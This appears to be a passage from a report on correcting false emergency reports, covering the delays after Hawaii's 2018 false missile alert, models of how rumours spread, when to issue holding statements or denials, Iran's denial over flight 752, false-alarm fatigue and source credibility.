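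The first sign in the room that the message had reached the public came after one minute, at 8:08, when the officer's own phone sounded the alert tone. Verifying that there had been no launch took about two more minutes. The other officers had understood that the recording was a drill, and by 8:10 the state's adjutant general, Joe Logan, had been in touch with US Pacific Command, the military headquarters the drill was imitating, and both sides knew the alert was false.

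Authorising and publishing the correction took the remaining 35 minutes. The agency cancelled the alert in its software at 8:12, or at 8:13 according to the same-day statement by the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018). This kept the alert from reaching more phones, such as those of passengers getting off a plane, but sent nothing to people who had already read it. Staff then contacted county emergency agencies and radio and television stations until 8:26, while calls from the public jammed the agency's phone lines. At 8:20 the agency posted on Facebook and Twitter that there was no threat. Governor David Ige had known this since 8:09 but did not repost the notice until 8:24 because he did not know his Twitter password.

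At 8:27 staff met to discuss sending a second message over the alert system itself. They settled on the Civil Emergency Message category and at 8:30 telephoned the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the national alert network. They got through on the second attempt, and after 45 seconds everyone on the call agreed that the category was right. A manager logged in at 8:31 to create the correction, which went out at 8:45. On these figures, authorising the correction took 21 minutes, 17 of them before the meeting began, and publishing it took 14. The false alert had gone out two minutes after the drill started because the software had a template for it, but there was no template for retracting it.

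Hawaii's emergency management agency said it sent the correction after "getting authorization" from FEMA, but it may not have needed to ask. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Alerting* (2018), FEMA's position was that the state needed no approval and could have retracted the alert at any time. The call to FEMA was short, but officials had first spent time working out what the rules allowed. Tulsi Gabbard, who represented Hawaii in Congress, had no such procedure to follow. She checked with the Hawaii National Guard and at 8:19 tweeted that the alert was false, a minute before the agency did.

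The Pentagon image of 2023 shows a similar pause between knowing and publishing.

| Part of the delay | Hawaii, to the agency's first post | Hawaii, to the correction on the alert system | Pentagon image, to the fire department's tweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 1 minute | 1 minute | 88 minutes from the earliest known tweet, or 4 from the first widely followed one |
| Verifying | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | About 5 minutes |
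| Authorising and publishing | 10 minutes | 35 minutes | About 12 minutes |
| Total until publication | 13 minutes | 38 minutes | 105 minutes, or 21 |
| Reaching | Unknown | Probably seconds for most phones | Unknown |

The two cases differ most in how easily the institution notices the false report, because the Hawaii agency had sent it itself, including to its own staff's phones. The Hawaii timings therefore understate the time needed to notice an AI-generated event, and usually the time needed to verify it, but the delays in authorising and publishing a correction could occur in any organisation.

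### The FCC's findings and recommendations

The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* (2018) attributed the false missile alert and the 38-minute delay in correcting it to a combination of human error and inadequate safeguards, and concluded that reasonable safeguards and protocols would have prevented both. The Hawaii agency had spent months refining its checklist for missile drills, but the FCC official Nicole McGinnis told a Senate committee in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2018) that the checklist contained no protocol for sending an all-clear. It also had no step for informing the agency's own public information officer.

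Overloaded phone networks seem to explain less of the 38-minute delay in correcting Hawaii's false missile alert than officials first suggested. NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018) quotes a state review, according to which key personnel could not reach one another because the wireless networks were saturated. Employees of Hawaii's emergency management agency had access to two federal services that give emergency staff's calls priority on crowded networks, but none reported using them during the 38 minutes. The FCC also found no evidence that congestion had kept the agency from reaching FEMA or the state and local authorities.

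Several of the recommendations would help agencies correct false alerts faster. Emergency agencies should write standard procedures that require the correction to go out over the same systems as the mistake. They should also plan how to use social media and inform the press, and arrange backup lines to the people they will need to reach. Hawaii had by then created a template for correcting false alerts, which should remove much of the 14 minutes spent on publishing. Before the incident, federal rules had not pushed states to prepare. The FCC later noted that its rules on state alert plans did not specify procedures for preventing or correcting false alerts.

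One of Hawaii's reforms, which requires two qualified officers to approve every alert and test, could slow corrections if it also applies to them. A second officer would have stopped the false alert, because only one person in the room believed a missile was coming. Exempting corrections from the rule would be unwise, since a mistaken all-clear during a real attack would bring people out of shelter. Keeping two qualified people on duty at all times would be safer, because the second approval would then take only seconds.

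The rule of correcting a false alert through the same systems that sent it applies only partly to fabricated events, because responders seldom control the channel that carried the report. In Hawaii, most people who received the correction had also received the warning. If the Arlington fire department had sent an alert to every phone in the county, it would have told many people about a rumour they had never heard.

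### What people did while they waited

In a survey of 418 people by the researchers Richard Ling and Brett Oppegaard, only 28% said they had believed the Hawaii alert at first, while 45% had been unsure and 27% had not believed it. Interviewers from the University of Delaware, who arrived two days after the alert, heard from many people who had been frightened, but the most common reaction was confusion. A quick correction can help people who are unsure the most, because they are already looking for one.

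People looked in many places to confirm the alert. Sarah DeYoung, a disaster researcher whose survey features in the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*, calls this "social milling", in which people watch what others are doing and compare notes before they act. Her respondents turned to major news outlets and social media. Some residents doubted the warning because they heard no sirens, though sirens did sound in a few places. In Ling and Oppegaard's survey, 27% checked no other source, so a correction they had to look for would not have reached them.

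People tend to check an alert before acting on it, which gives responders some time to correct a false one. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) notes that there is almost always a gap between receiving an alert and taking protective action. A correction can prevent the action if it arrives during that gap, but later it can only stop action already under way. In Hawaii, drivers had parked in a motorway tunnel for shelter and people had telephoned their families to say goodbye before the correction came.

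The threat also had a time limit. A missile from North Korea would have given Hawaii roughly 12 to 15 minutes' warning, so the agency's first post, after 13 minutes, came at about the time the missile would have landed. By 8:45 anyone who knew the flight time had reason to think the alert was false. Many invented emergencies, such as a rumour that the water is poisoned, have no such limit and are no less plausible after a quarter of an hour.

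*Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019), a study by researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, compared tweets from the 38 minutes before the 8:45 retraction with those from the 38 minutes after it. Removing retweets and quote tweets from the initial 127,125 left 14,530, of which 5,880 came before the retraction and 8,650 after it. In the earlier tweets, people tried to take in the alert, passed it on, asked whether it was real and expressed fear. After the retraction, people still shared information and expressed emotion, but three new themes appeared: they blamed the authorities, complained that they had not known how to shelter, and asked how they could trust the next warning.

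Some of the blame was for the delay, so a slow correction may damage trust as well as prolong fear. The study does not measure how much. Murthy and colleagues identified themes without reporting how common each was, and they selected tweets by keyword, so some of the writers may have been far from Hawaii. Their "before" period also runs until about 25 minutes after Gabbard and the agency had corrected the alert on Twitter, so much of it contains both alarm and correction.

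Three days later, the Japanese broadcaster NHK sent some 300,000 followers of its news and disaster service a false report of a North Korean launch, then posted a correction within five minutes. The public reaction was milder than in Hawaii. The much faster correction may have helped, but NHK's message also reached far fewer people, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of speed.

### What a minute is worth

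In Hawaii the alert's audience hardly grew after 8:07, because wireless carriers and most broadcasters relayed it within seconds. A faster correction would have left about the same number of people alarmed, but for less time. If everyone had learned the truth after 13 minutes instead of 38, the total time people spent in fear or doubt would have fallen by about two-thirds.

The early posts achieved much less than that because only some people saw them. In DeYoung's survey, 16% of respondents had seen and shared Gabbard's tweet. If those 16% had learned the truth at 8:19 and everyone else at 8:45, the average wait would have been 34 minutes, only four minutes shorter than with no early post. The real average was probably lower, since others must have seen the tweet without sharing it or heard the news on the radio.

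An online rumour is different because its audience grows while the responder is working. The simplest model assumes that the number of people who have seen the report doubles at a fixed interval:

E(T) = E₀ × 2^(T/d)

If the number of people who have seen a false report doubles every 10 minutes, correcting it after 38 minutes instead of 13 leaves 2^(25/10), or about 5.7, times as many people exposed. Each further minute of delay increases the number exposed by about 7%. The 10-minute doubling time is an illustrative assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. With a doubling time of 5 minutes the ratio is 32, and with 30 minutes it is 1.8.

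The model also assumes that growth is steady, that the supply of new viewers never runs out, and that the correction stops all further spread as soon as it appears. The second assumption is the easiest to relax. If at most K people will ever see the report, growth slows as the audience fills up:

E(T) = K / (1 + (K/E₀ − 1) × 2^(−T/d))

In the table, K is one million and d is still 10 minutes, but d is now the doubling time only while the audience is small.

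| Had seen it at the start | Have seen it after 13 minutes | Have seen it after 38 minutes | Ratio | Extra people exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,500 | 13,800 | 5.6 | 11,300 |
| 100,000 | 215,000 | 607,000 | 2.8 | 393,000 |
| 500,000 | 711,000 | 933,000 | 1.3 | 222,000 |

The ratio falls as the rumour matures, but the number of extra people exposed is highest in the middle row. When half the possible audience has already seen the report, another 25 minutes exposes 222,000 more people, so a fast response still matters when a responder hears about a rumour late.

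The audience for a false report is unlikely to grow steadily. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020) reports that very large cascades, or chains of reposts, grow mainly by broadcast, meaning that most people get the message directly from the source or from an important intermediary. The audience therefore tends to jump when a large account posts, as it did at 10:06 on the morning of the Pentagon image. Saving a minute just before such a jump matters far more than saving an average minute, but a responder cannot know in advance when the jump will come. It can therefore make sense to call newsrooms and the operators of large accounts before drafting a message for everyone else.

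Nor does a correction stop the spread on its own. It may slow it, as *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* found for notes attached to posts on X, provided that the note appears before most of the reposting is over. Many people who have seen the false report will also never see the correction. If s is the share who do, the number left misinformed is:

U = E(T) × (1 − s)

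In the doubling model, a correction issued after 13 minutes that reaches 10% of the people exposed leaves as many people misinformed as one issued after 38 minutes that reaches 84%. A reach of 10% is plausible, since the Arlington fire department's tweet drew only about 11% as many views as a single false post. Some of the tweet's viewers had probably never seen the false report, although other accounts and news outlets also carried the denial.

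An agency can send a fast message that reaches few people, then a slower one that reaches many. Hawaii did both, but it could have started discussing the second message at 8:10 and did not do so until 8:27.

The model can also help agencies decide which part of the delay to shorten. If an online rumour doubles every 10 minutes and the response follows Hawaii's timings, cutting the two minutes of verification to zero would reduce exposure by 13%, while cutting the 35 minutes of authorising and publishing to zero would reduce it by 91%. No agency can authorise and publish instantly, but templates and standing permission to use them could save far more time than faster checking, without the risk of issuing a mistaken denial. Saving half an hour on approvals matters much less when the check itself is slow, such as when a laboratory needs a day to test a water supply.

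### Whether false news travels faster

The growth model includes a doubling time for the false report but no assumption about how quickly true information spreads. The study most often cited on this point, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral's *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), covers about 126,000 Twitter cascades between 2006 and 2017, spread by about three million people. Six fact-checking organisations had investigated the stories, and their verdicts agreed in 95% to 98% of cases.

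True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people, and 20 times as long to form a chain of ten successive retweets. True stories rarely spread to more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. The accounts that spread false stories had fewer followers on average and were less active. After controlling for such differences, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that false stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted. Bots accelerated true and false news equally, so the gap came from human choices.

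Vosoughi and colleagues propose novelty as the explanation. They found that false rumours were less similar than true ones to a sample of what users had seen on Twitter in the previous 60 days. Replies to false stories also expressed more surprise and disgust. An invented explosion at a famous building would also be novel. However, the finding is a correlation, and the researchers do not claim that novelty causes people to retweet.

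The findings apply less directly to crisis response than they appear to. The gap between true and false news was smaller for terrorism and natural disasters than for politics. More importantly, the study compared false stories with unrelated true stories, not with their own corrections. A correction revealing that a frightening report was a hoax may itself be surprising, and may spread better than the average true story. The data also end in 2017, before users could buy a "verified" mark or generate a photograph from a text prompt.

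*Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021), by Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander, later narrowed the claim by reanalysing the same cascades. Big cascades tend to be deeper and broader than small ones regardless of content, so Juul and Ugander compared true and false cascades of the same size, and almost all the differences in shape disappeared. False news seems to spread by much the same mechanism as true news, except that people are more likely to pass it on.

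A modest difference in people's readiness to share a story can produce a large difference in its reach, because the effect compounds. If one story gains 1.7 times as many new sharers per round as another, it will have about 14 times as many in the fifth round. Compounding can also help responders. Suppose every 100 people who share a report lead another 120 to share it. If a correction makes people a quarter less likely to pass it on, 120 becomes 90 and the report starts to die out, even though most of the people who would have shared it still do.

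Another problem with measuring depth is that researchers often have to infer who reposted from whom. *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* (2024) rebuilt cascades under different assumptions and compared their structural virality, a measure of how far a message spreads from person to person instead of directly from one source. The results differed significantly between settings, and the widest gaps were generally with a standard method that infers the chain from the timing of posts. This makes the 20-fold difference in the time to reach a depth of ten less secure than the six-fold difference in the time to reach 1,500 people, because counting how many people have shared a story does not require knowing whom they got it from.

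### Whether a correction can come too late

Another argument for speed is that a false belief becomes harder to dislodge once it has formed, so a correction works best if it arrives first. *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) tested this in two experiments with 2,683 participants. Each person rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines from social media on a scale of 1 to 4. A tag reading "true" or "false" appeared immediately before, alongside or immediately after each headline, and a control group saw no tags. A week later everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

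The tags worked best when people saw them after the headlines. A week later, this group misclassified 25.3% fewer headlines than the control group, compared with 8.6% fewer for people who saw the tags alongside the headlines. Tags shown beforehand had little effect, with 6.6% more errors than the control group in the first experiment and 5.7% fewer in the second. Brashier and colleagues suggest that a tag works like feedback on an answer, which people are more likely to remember if they have already made a judgement. If people mainly resisted giving up a belief, tags shown beforehand should have worked best, because people would not yet have formed one.

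The advantage of showing the tag after the headline is less clear for false headlines alone. Tags shown afterwards lowered their ratings by 0.12 points on the four-point scale and tags shown alongside lowered them by 0.08, a difference that was not statistically significant. Much of the overall advantage came from true headlines, which people were more inclined to believe a week later if the "true" tag had followed them. An agency denying an explosion is mostly concerned with false headlines, for which a label on the post and a correction straight after it worked about equally well.

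In this experiment, the corrections shown "after" also came only seconds later. Brashier and colleagues did not test a correction that arrives after 38 minutes, when people may have acted on the report or repeated it to others. They do suggest that a longer gap might help people remember the correction, because delayed feedback sometimes improves learning. A delay could suit a fact-checker who wants readers to know the truth next week, but it would be a poor choice during a bank run, when what people believe in the next ten minutes matters more.

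The result therefore weakens only one argument for speed. People who have already read a false report can still learn that it is false, so a late correction is worth sending. Preventing exposure is still better where possible because, as Brashier and colleagues point out, seeing a false headline even once makes it seem truer.

One correction may not be enough, however early it comes. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* tracked people for two weeks after they saw warnings about false political headlines and found that the warnings helped only briefly. The effect of a correction may fade more slowly for a false crisis event, such as a fabricated bridge collapse, because it does not appeal to political loyalties. But memory fades in both cases, and an agency that corrected a rumour within minutes may have to repeat the correction days later, when the same video circulates again.

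## What to say before the facts are known

While staff are still checking a report, an agency can stay silent, deny the report or issue a holding statement. A holding statement sets out what the agency knows, what it is checking and when it will give its next update, without confirming or denying the event. Of the three options, a denial can do the most good if the report is false, because it may end the rumour, and the most harm if the event is real.

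### Comparing the three options

Here p now stands for the probability that the report is false. The harm values below are invented for illustration, and one unit is the harm a false report does when nobody answers it.

| | Cost if the report is false | Cost if the report is true | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 1 | 0 | p |
| Holding statement | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Denial | 0 | 20 | 20 × (1 − p) |

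In the example, silence does no harm if the report is true, assuming that real warnings go out separately. If there has been an explosion, sirens and phone alerts reach the people in danger whatever the press office does about the rumour. A holding statement does a little harm either way. If the report is false, some people stay worried until the next update, and if it is true, some may wait for that update before they act.

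A holding statement has a lower expected loss than silence when p, the probability that the report is false, is above 0.2. Denial has a lower expected loss than a holding statement only when 20 × (1 − p) is below 0.2, which means p must be above 0.99. If an agency is 90% sure a report is false, denying it has an expected loss of 2, ten times that of a holding statement.

If the agency could choose only between silence and denial, it should deny the report once p passed 20/21, or about 0.95. Being able to issue a holding statement therefore raises how confident it must be before denying the report. Moving from 90% to 99% means raising the odds from 9 to 99, which takes evidence 11 times as likely to appear if nothing has happened as if something has. A fire crew that reaches the address of a supposed explosion and finds an undamaged building provides much stronger evidence than that. For a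 rumour of poisoned water, such evidence may take a day to arrive, and the agency has to rely on the holding statement until then.

### What changes the numbers

The best response depends on the probability that the report is false (p) and on the harm done by silence about a false report (s), by a wrong denial (d) and by a holding statement (h). A holding statement is better than silence when p is above h/s, and a denial is better than a holding statement when p is above 1 − h/d. If h is 0.2 and d is 20, the agency needs to be 99% sure that the report is false before denying it. A wrong denial about drinking water could lead people to drink poison, and if that raises d to 200, the agency needs to be 99.9% sure. For a distant accident that nobody can act on, d might be 2, and 90% would be enough.

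The harm from silence does not affect the second threshold, the one for a denial. If a false report is starting a bank run and the harm from silence is 10, a holding statement is worth issuing at any p above 0.02, but a denial still requires a p of 0.99. Urgency is a reason to speak sooner, but does not by itself justify a denial on weaker evidence.

Denial can become the better choice if a holding statement fails to calm people. Depositors who read that the regulator is "looking into" their bank may rush to withdraw their money. If the holding statement's harm is scored at 2 when the report is false and still at 0.2 when it is true, denial becomes better once p, the probability that the report is false, reaches about 0.91. Some offices, however, are the channel for real warnings. If the harm from their silence about a true report is scored at 5, a holding statement is better than silence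 at every value of p.

These harms fall on the public. Officials may also consider how embarrassing it would be to admit what their own side has done, which makes them underestimate the harm of a denial.

### Iran's denial of shooting down flight 752

Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 left Tehran at 6:12 a.m. on 8 January 2020, about four hours after Iran had fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. According to Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), an Iranian air-defence operator, who had probably mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile, fired at it at 6:14 and again thirty seconds later. The plane crashed at 6:18, killing all 176 people on board.

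The pilot of an Iranian airliner descending towards Tehran had already told the control tower that he had seen the missiles in the air, and the controller had pressed him for details. Global Affairs Canada argues that this account was immediately available to Iran's civil aviation authorities.

That day a spokesman for the roads ministry said an engine fire had made the pilot lose control, and the ministry's communications director, Qasem Biniaz, denied that a missile had hit the plane. An armed forces spokesman called reports of a missile "ridiculous" and part of American "psychological warfare". On 9 January Ali Abedzadeh, the head of the Civil Aviation Organization, told reporters "we can say for sure" that there had been no missile. Garneau (2021) recalled in *Remarks* that Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, announced the same day that multiple sources indicated Iranian missiles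 had brought the plane down. The New York Times published a resident's video of a missile exploding beside the aircraft, and Bellingcat traced the first footage of the strike to the sky above Parand, a town near the airport.

On 10 January Abedzadeh told a televised news conference that he was "certain" no missile had hit the plane, and challenged Western governments to share their evidence. Hours later, going by the date Global Affairs Canada gives, Iran admitted that its own forces had shot the plane down through "human error". Protests began on 11 January and lasted five days.

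Canada was in dispute with Iran over reparations when it published this account, but Iran's own investigation confirms the missiles and includes the transcript of the pilot's exchange with the tower. It is less certain what each official knew. Anyone who knew about the missiles was lying, and a better estimate of p would not have stopped them. The example is more useful for a spokesman who knew only that a plane had crashed. Iran had just attacked American forces and expected a counterstrike, and nobody had yet analysed the flight recorders, so he could not have been 99% sure that no missile was involved. He could safely have said on the first morning that the plane had crashed, that the cause was unknown and that investigators had the recorders.

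Generative AI gives honest officials a new way to make this mistake. A spokesman who sees a video of a missile strike may now suspect it is AI-generated, and a detector may flag it as fake. Even if the video is fake, the strike may still have happened, as the attack in Riyadh did.

### Acting without announcing

An agency can protect people from an event without asserting that it happened, as Network Rail did when it stopped trains in Lancaster. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) uses the same trade-off between a minor precaution and a possible catastrophe to explain why the body's defences, such as pain and anxiety, often respond when there is no danger.

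Stopping trains and denying the report therefore call for different levels of confidence. If wrongly running trains is ten thousand times as harmful as wrongly stopping them, as assumed for Lancaster, the railway should stop traffic unless it is more than 99.99% sure that the report is false. Under the assumptions above, it could deny the report at 99%. Between those figures, it could reasonably stop trains and deny the report, but passengers would hear that the bridge was sound while their train stood still. It would be better to say that there is no sign of damage so far and that trains will wait until engineers have inspected the bridge.

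Even if they were determined to hide the missile strike, officials in Tehran could have taken precautions, such as keeping planes on the ground and giving the crash as the reason. Departures stopped after the crash but resumed at 7:49, an hour and a half later. Global Affairs Canada found that Iran never sent airlines a safety notice about the airspace around the capital.

A cordon or an evacuation can look like confirmation that the crisis is real, especially alongside a convincing picture, so the agency should say at once that it is a precaution. People often forgive a needless precaution more easily than the lack of a needed one. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* contrasts the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière, a Caribbean volcano, with the failures to warn at Ontake in Japan in 2014 and Whakaari in New Zealand in 2019. The eruption feared at La Soufrière did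 not follow, yet later assessments judged the evacuation justified, while the failures to warn drew lasting criticism.

### What a holding statement contains

The World Health Organization's advice to health authorities, as *Key topics in pandemic health risk communication* summarises it, is to be candid about risks and forthcoming about what is known and what is not. A holding statement applies that advice to a report that is a few minutes old. For an invented bridge, it might read:

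> 14:10. We are checking a report of damage to Harbour Bridge. We have not confirmed any damage. We have closed the bridge while engineers inspect it. Please use the tunnel. We will post the next update here at 14:40.

Every sentence in the statement is true whether or not the bridge is damaged. The statement names the place, tells drivers what to do and explains the closure. The time at the top matters because people will pass on screenshots after the facts have changed. The promised update gives people a reason to wait instead of looking for answers elsewhere, but the agency then has to post something at 14:40, even if the engineers are still working. The message is about 190 characters long, so it would also fit into an American phone alert, which allows up to 360.

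A statement without specific facts, such as "We are aware of reports and are monitoring the situation," neither confirms nor denies anything, but it leaves drivers no better informed than silence would.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Officials often fear that saying "we don't know yet" will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested a related concern, that admitting uncertainty lowers trust. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tiger numbers or global warming. The text gave a single figure, the figure with a range, or the figure with a remark that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the writers was 4.55 with the single figure, 4.58 with the range and 4.19 with the vague remark. The second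 experiment did not reproduce this loss of trust in the source, although the vague wording again lowered trust in the number itself. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, also found no effect of a numerical range on trust in the source in a survey experiment with 10,519 people.

For a rumoured explosion, the nearest equivalent to a numerical range is to state exactly what is uncertain, for example that crews have checked the north side of a building but not yet the south. This is an inference from the experiments, which did not test it.

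Other studies looked at what happens when a confident statement turns out to be wrong. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) describes a November 2020 experiment in which 328 British adults imagined a government representative announcing a vaccine. One group read that it was 60% effective. The other read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate and that some things might still be unknown. Both groups then learned that the best research put the figure nearer 40%. They had trusted the representative equally at first, but the group that read the confident version lost more trust, by about a third of a standard deviation. The new figure fell outside the stated range too, so admitting uncertainty helped even though the estimate was wrong. However, the confident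 version also made firmer promises about lifting restrictions, which may explain some of the lost trust.

*When evidence changes*, by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, reports the closest experiment to a mistaken official denial. They showed 800 people a fictitious statement from a health authority saying that a new vaccine was not linked to inflammation of the heart muscle. One version admitted no uncertainty, another admitted uncertainty, and a third admitted and explained it. Participants then saw evidence that the statement was wrong. According to Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), an interview with Charlotte Dries, the authority lost less trust if it had admitted uncertainty, and explaining the uncertainty did not appear to do harm.

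Batteux and colleagues also cite research in which people saw forecasts about a terrorist attack and then learned that the attack had happened. The participants judged forecasters who had expressed uncertainty to be more credible and less deserving of blame.

The wider literature is less encouraging. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) describes the evidence as mixed. Reactions also differ within a single audience. In research on environmental risks reviewed in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25% and 49% of participants saw giving a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Prior beliefs may explain some of the difference. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public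 trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, expected people to lose trust in a source that hedged evidence they already agreed with. If so, residents who had rightly dismissed a hoax might think less of an agency that treated it as an open question.

None of these experiments put people in fear for their lives or gave them only minutes to decide. The results support admitting uncertainty over making a confident claim that may prove wrong, but they do not show how many people a holding statement would calm.

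### The risk of lending weight to a hoax

A holding statement can help a hoaxer. Before officials issue one, the only evidence may be a picture from an unknown account. Afterwards, news sites can truthfully report that officials are investigating an explosion, and people who never saw the picture will hear about the supposed explosion. A forger could plan for this and use the statement as the first real document in an invented story.

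The risk that a holding statement will spread a rumour is greatest when few people have heard it. If only a few hundred people have seen a clip, the loss from silence might be 0.1, less than the 0.2 for a holding statement, even if the clip is certainly false. The agency should then check quietly and answer anyone who asks. Once large accounts or broadcasters have carried the report, a statement adds little to its audience, and people will keep speculating if nobody answers. Even if publicity raised the loss from a holding statement from 0.2 to 0.5, issuing one would still be the best choice for any p between 0.5 and 0.975.

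Careful wording and placement can limit how much a statement spreads the rumour. The agency can reply where the rumour is circulating instead of alerting the whole county, and leave out the picture. It can also begin with something it has observed, such as that no emergency calls have come from the area, so that headline writers have a fact to use other than the allegation. A denial would also repeat the allegation, so the risk of spreading it is a stronger argument for silence than for an early denial.

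### Whether false alarms reduce later compliance

An institution that acts on reports that are probably false will often be wrong. This could lead to what researchers call the cry-wolf effect, in which people who have lived through false alarms ignore a real warning.

On 9 January 2025, while several wildfires were burning, Los Angeles County sent an evacuation warning for the Kenneth Fire at 3:56 p.m. The county's *Emergency Alert Sent in Error* (2025) explains that the warning was meant for Calabasas, Agoura Hills and part of West Hills but went to nearly 10 million people. The message did not name those places. It told everyone that a warning "has been issued in your area", according to Campus Safety's *False Los Angeles Wildfire Evacuation Warnings Spark Panic* (2025).

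The map of the target area had failed to reach the alert network, and the software did not warn staff that the message would go to the whole county. According to the Office of Congressman Robert Garcia's *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report* (2025), the county cancelled the alert within 2 minutes 47 seconds and issued a corrected message 20 minutes later. That was quicker than Hawaii's 38 minutes. Ontario took 108 minutes to correct a false nuclear alert in 2020, according to Down To Earth's *False alerts — like the one sent during the Greater Los Angeles wildfires*. But some phones in Los Angeles County kept receiving old alerts for days. In a letter to Congress, the county (2025) blamed telephone equipment that had lost power and released stored messages when it came back on. The county has since added the date and time to its message templates.

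*From fire to fault* (Husker, Vaiciulyte and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed residents, found that the mistaken county-wide alert had little effect on trust in the phone alert system, and that people who had received more alerts trusted it more. The unhappiest residents were those who had to evacuate but had received a late alert or none. Firehouse's *Despite Push, Alert Not Sent to Altadena Residents Before Eaton Fire* reports that residents of west Altadena, where all but one of that fire's 19 deaths occurred, got their first alert nine hours after it started. Officials had expected the mistaken alert to do lasting damage. The county called it a "serious breach of public trust", and KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency* reports that elected leaders and emergency managers broadly accepted that it had made later alerts less credible.

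One mistake during a real disaster is a weak test of whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings, because people could see that there were fires. Tornado warnings are a better test, since about three in four in the United States are false alarms. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and compared their answers with the false alarm rates in their counties. The actual rate did not predict whether people took protective action. Surprisingly, people who believed false alarms were common were more likely to do so.

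Casualty records are less reassuring than surveys, which record what people remember or say they do. Simmons and Sutter (2009), discussed in Lim and colleagues' review, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm rates, after controlling for factors such as storm strength. A one-standard-deviation increase in that rate was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. Another study in that review found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the National Weather Service, so an agency cannot protect its credibility simply by warning less.

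*Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) uses phone location data from 17 million devices to examine what people did within minutes of more than 3,000 air-raid alerts between March and September 2022. People moved quickly after alerts in the first months but responded much less later. The decline was steepest where people had recently spent long periods under alert, which suggests fatigue. Tests found that it was not because people had learned to discount unreliable alerts or had found shelter closer by. Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that the public's response prevented 35% to 45% of potential civilian casualties, and that people could have avoided 8% to 15% of the casualties that did occur had they kept responding as they did at first.

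None of these studies covers alarms that a hoaxer provoked. People might blame the hoaxer and forgive the agency, or decide that the agency is easy to fool. In either case, the Ukrainian result is a reason to keep precautions narrow. If frequent alerts wear people out even when the danger is real, an agency facing a series of false reports of bridge collapses should close only the bridge named in each report, without sending an alert to phones across the county.

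## Source credibility: who is believed when correcting a false report

Most people who hear about an explosion cannot check for themselves, so they have to decide whom to believe. Source credibility is how far an audience regards a speaker as both informed and honest about the matter. Susmann and Wegener (2022), in *The independent effects of source expertise and trustworthiness on retraction believability*, call these two parts expertise and trustworthiness. Because the audience judges both, an agency can be right and truthful and still have little credibility.

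Impersonation adds a third requirement, which earlier researchers could mostly take for granted. The audience must be able to tell that the message comes from the named source. Otherwise a forger can exploit public trust in a fire department by copying its logo, or in a minister by cloning their voice.

### How much the speaker matters

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students booklets of four short articles on current controversies. Each article appeared with the same wording under different names. The one on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, for example, was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or Pravda, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. Beforehand, 94% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, while 1% had rated Pravda trustworthy.

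In the main analysis of 244 readings by 61 students, opinions moved towards the article in a net 23.0% of readings when most students trusted the source, compared with 6.6% when they did not. The students learned about as many facts from either kind of source, so they had taken in the distrusted articles without accepting them. Four weeks later, the net change had fallen to about 12% for trusted sources and risen to about 14% for distrusted ones, probably because students no longer connected what they remembered with its source.

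In a crisis, the speaker's reputation probably matters most in the first hours, when responders need it. Exposing the account that started a hoax may help for a day but less a month later, when people remember the reported explosion but not who reported it. But the experiment was about opinions, and its results varied by topic. For example, a film-gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than Fortune magazine on the future of cinemas.

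People also need to know who is speaking before they take in the message. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, had 435 people in Britain read an invented report about a waterworks that shut down after fish died in a river. In it, one named man blamed a drug company for dumping waste, and another later said there was no evidence for this. Some participants learned before each statement whether the speaker was a journalist with a record of accuracy or a blogger with a record of misleading claims. The others learned this only afterwards.

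When Hey and colleagues tested all participants 45 minutes later, a credible corrector had weakened the false claim's influence only on people who knew his record before they read the correction. An agency should therefore put its name and role at the start of a correction. Participants who knew only the accuser's name had believed his accusation about as readily as those who knew he was a reliable journalist, so an unknown account may start with more trust than it deserves. The timing of credentials may matter less online, because the researchers asked nine questions about the story before revealing the late credentials, which gave people time to settle on an interpretation.

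### Whether honesty matters more than expertise

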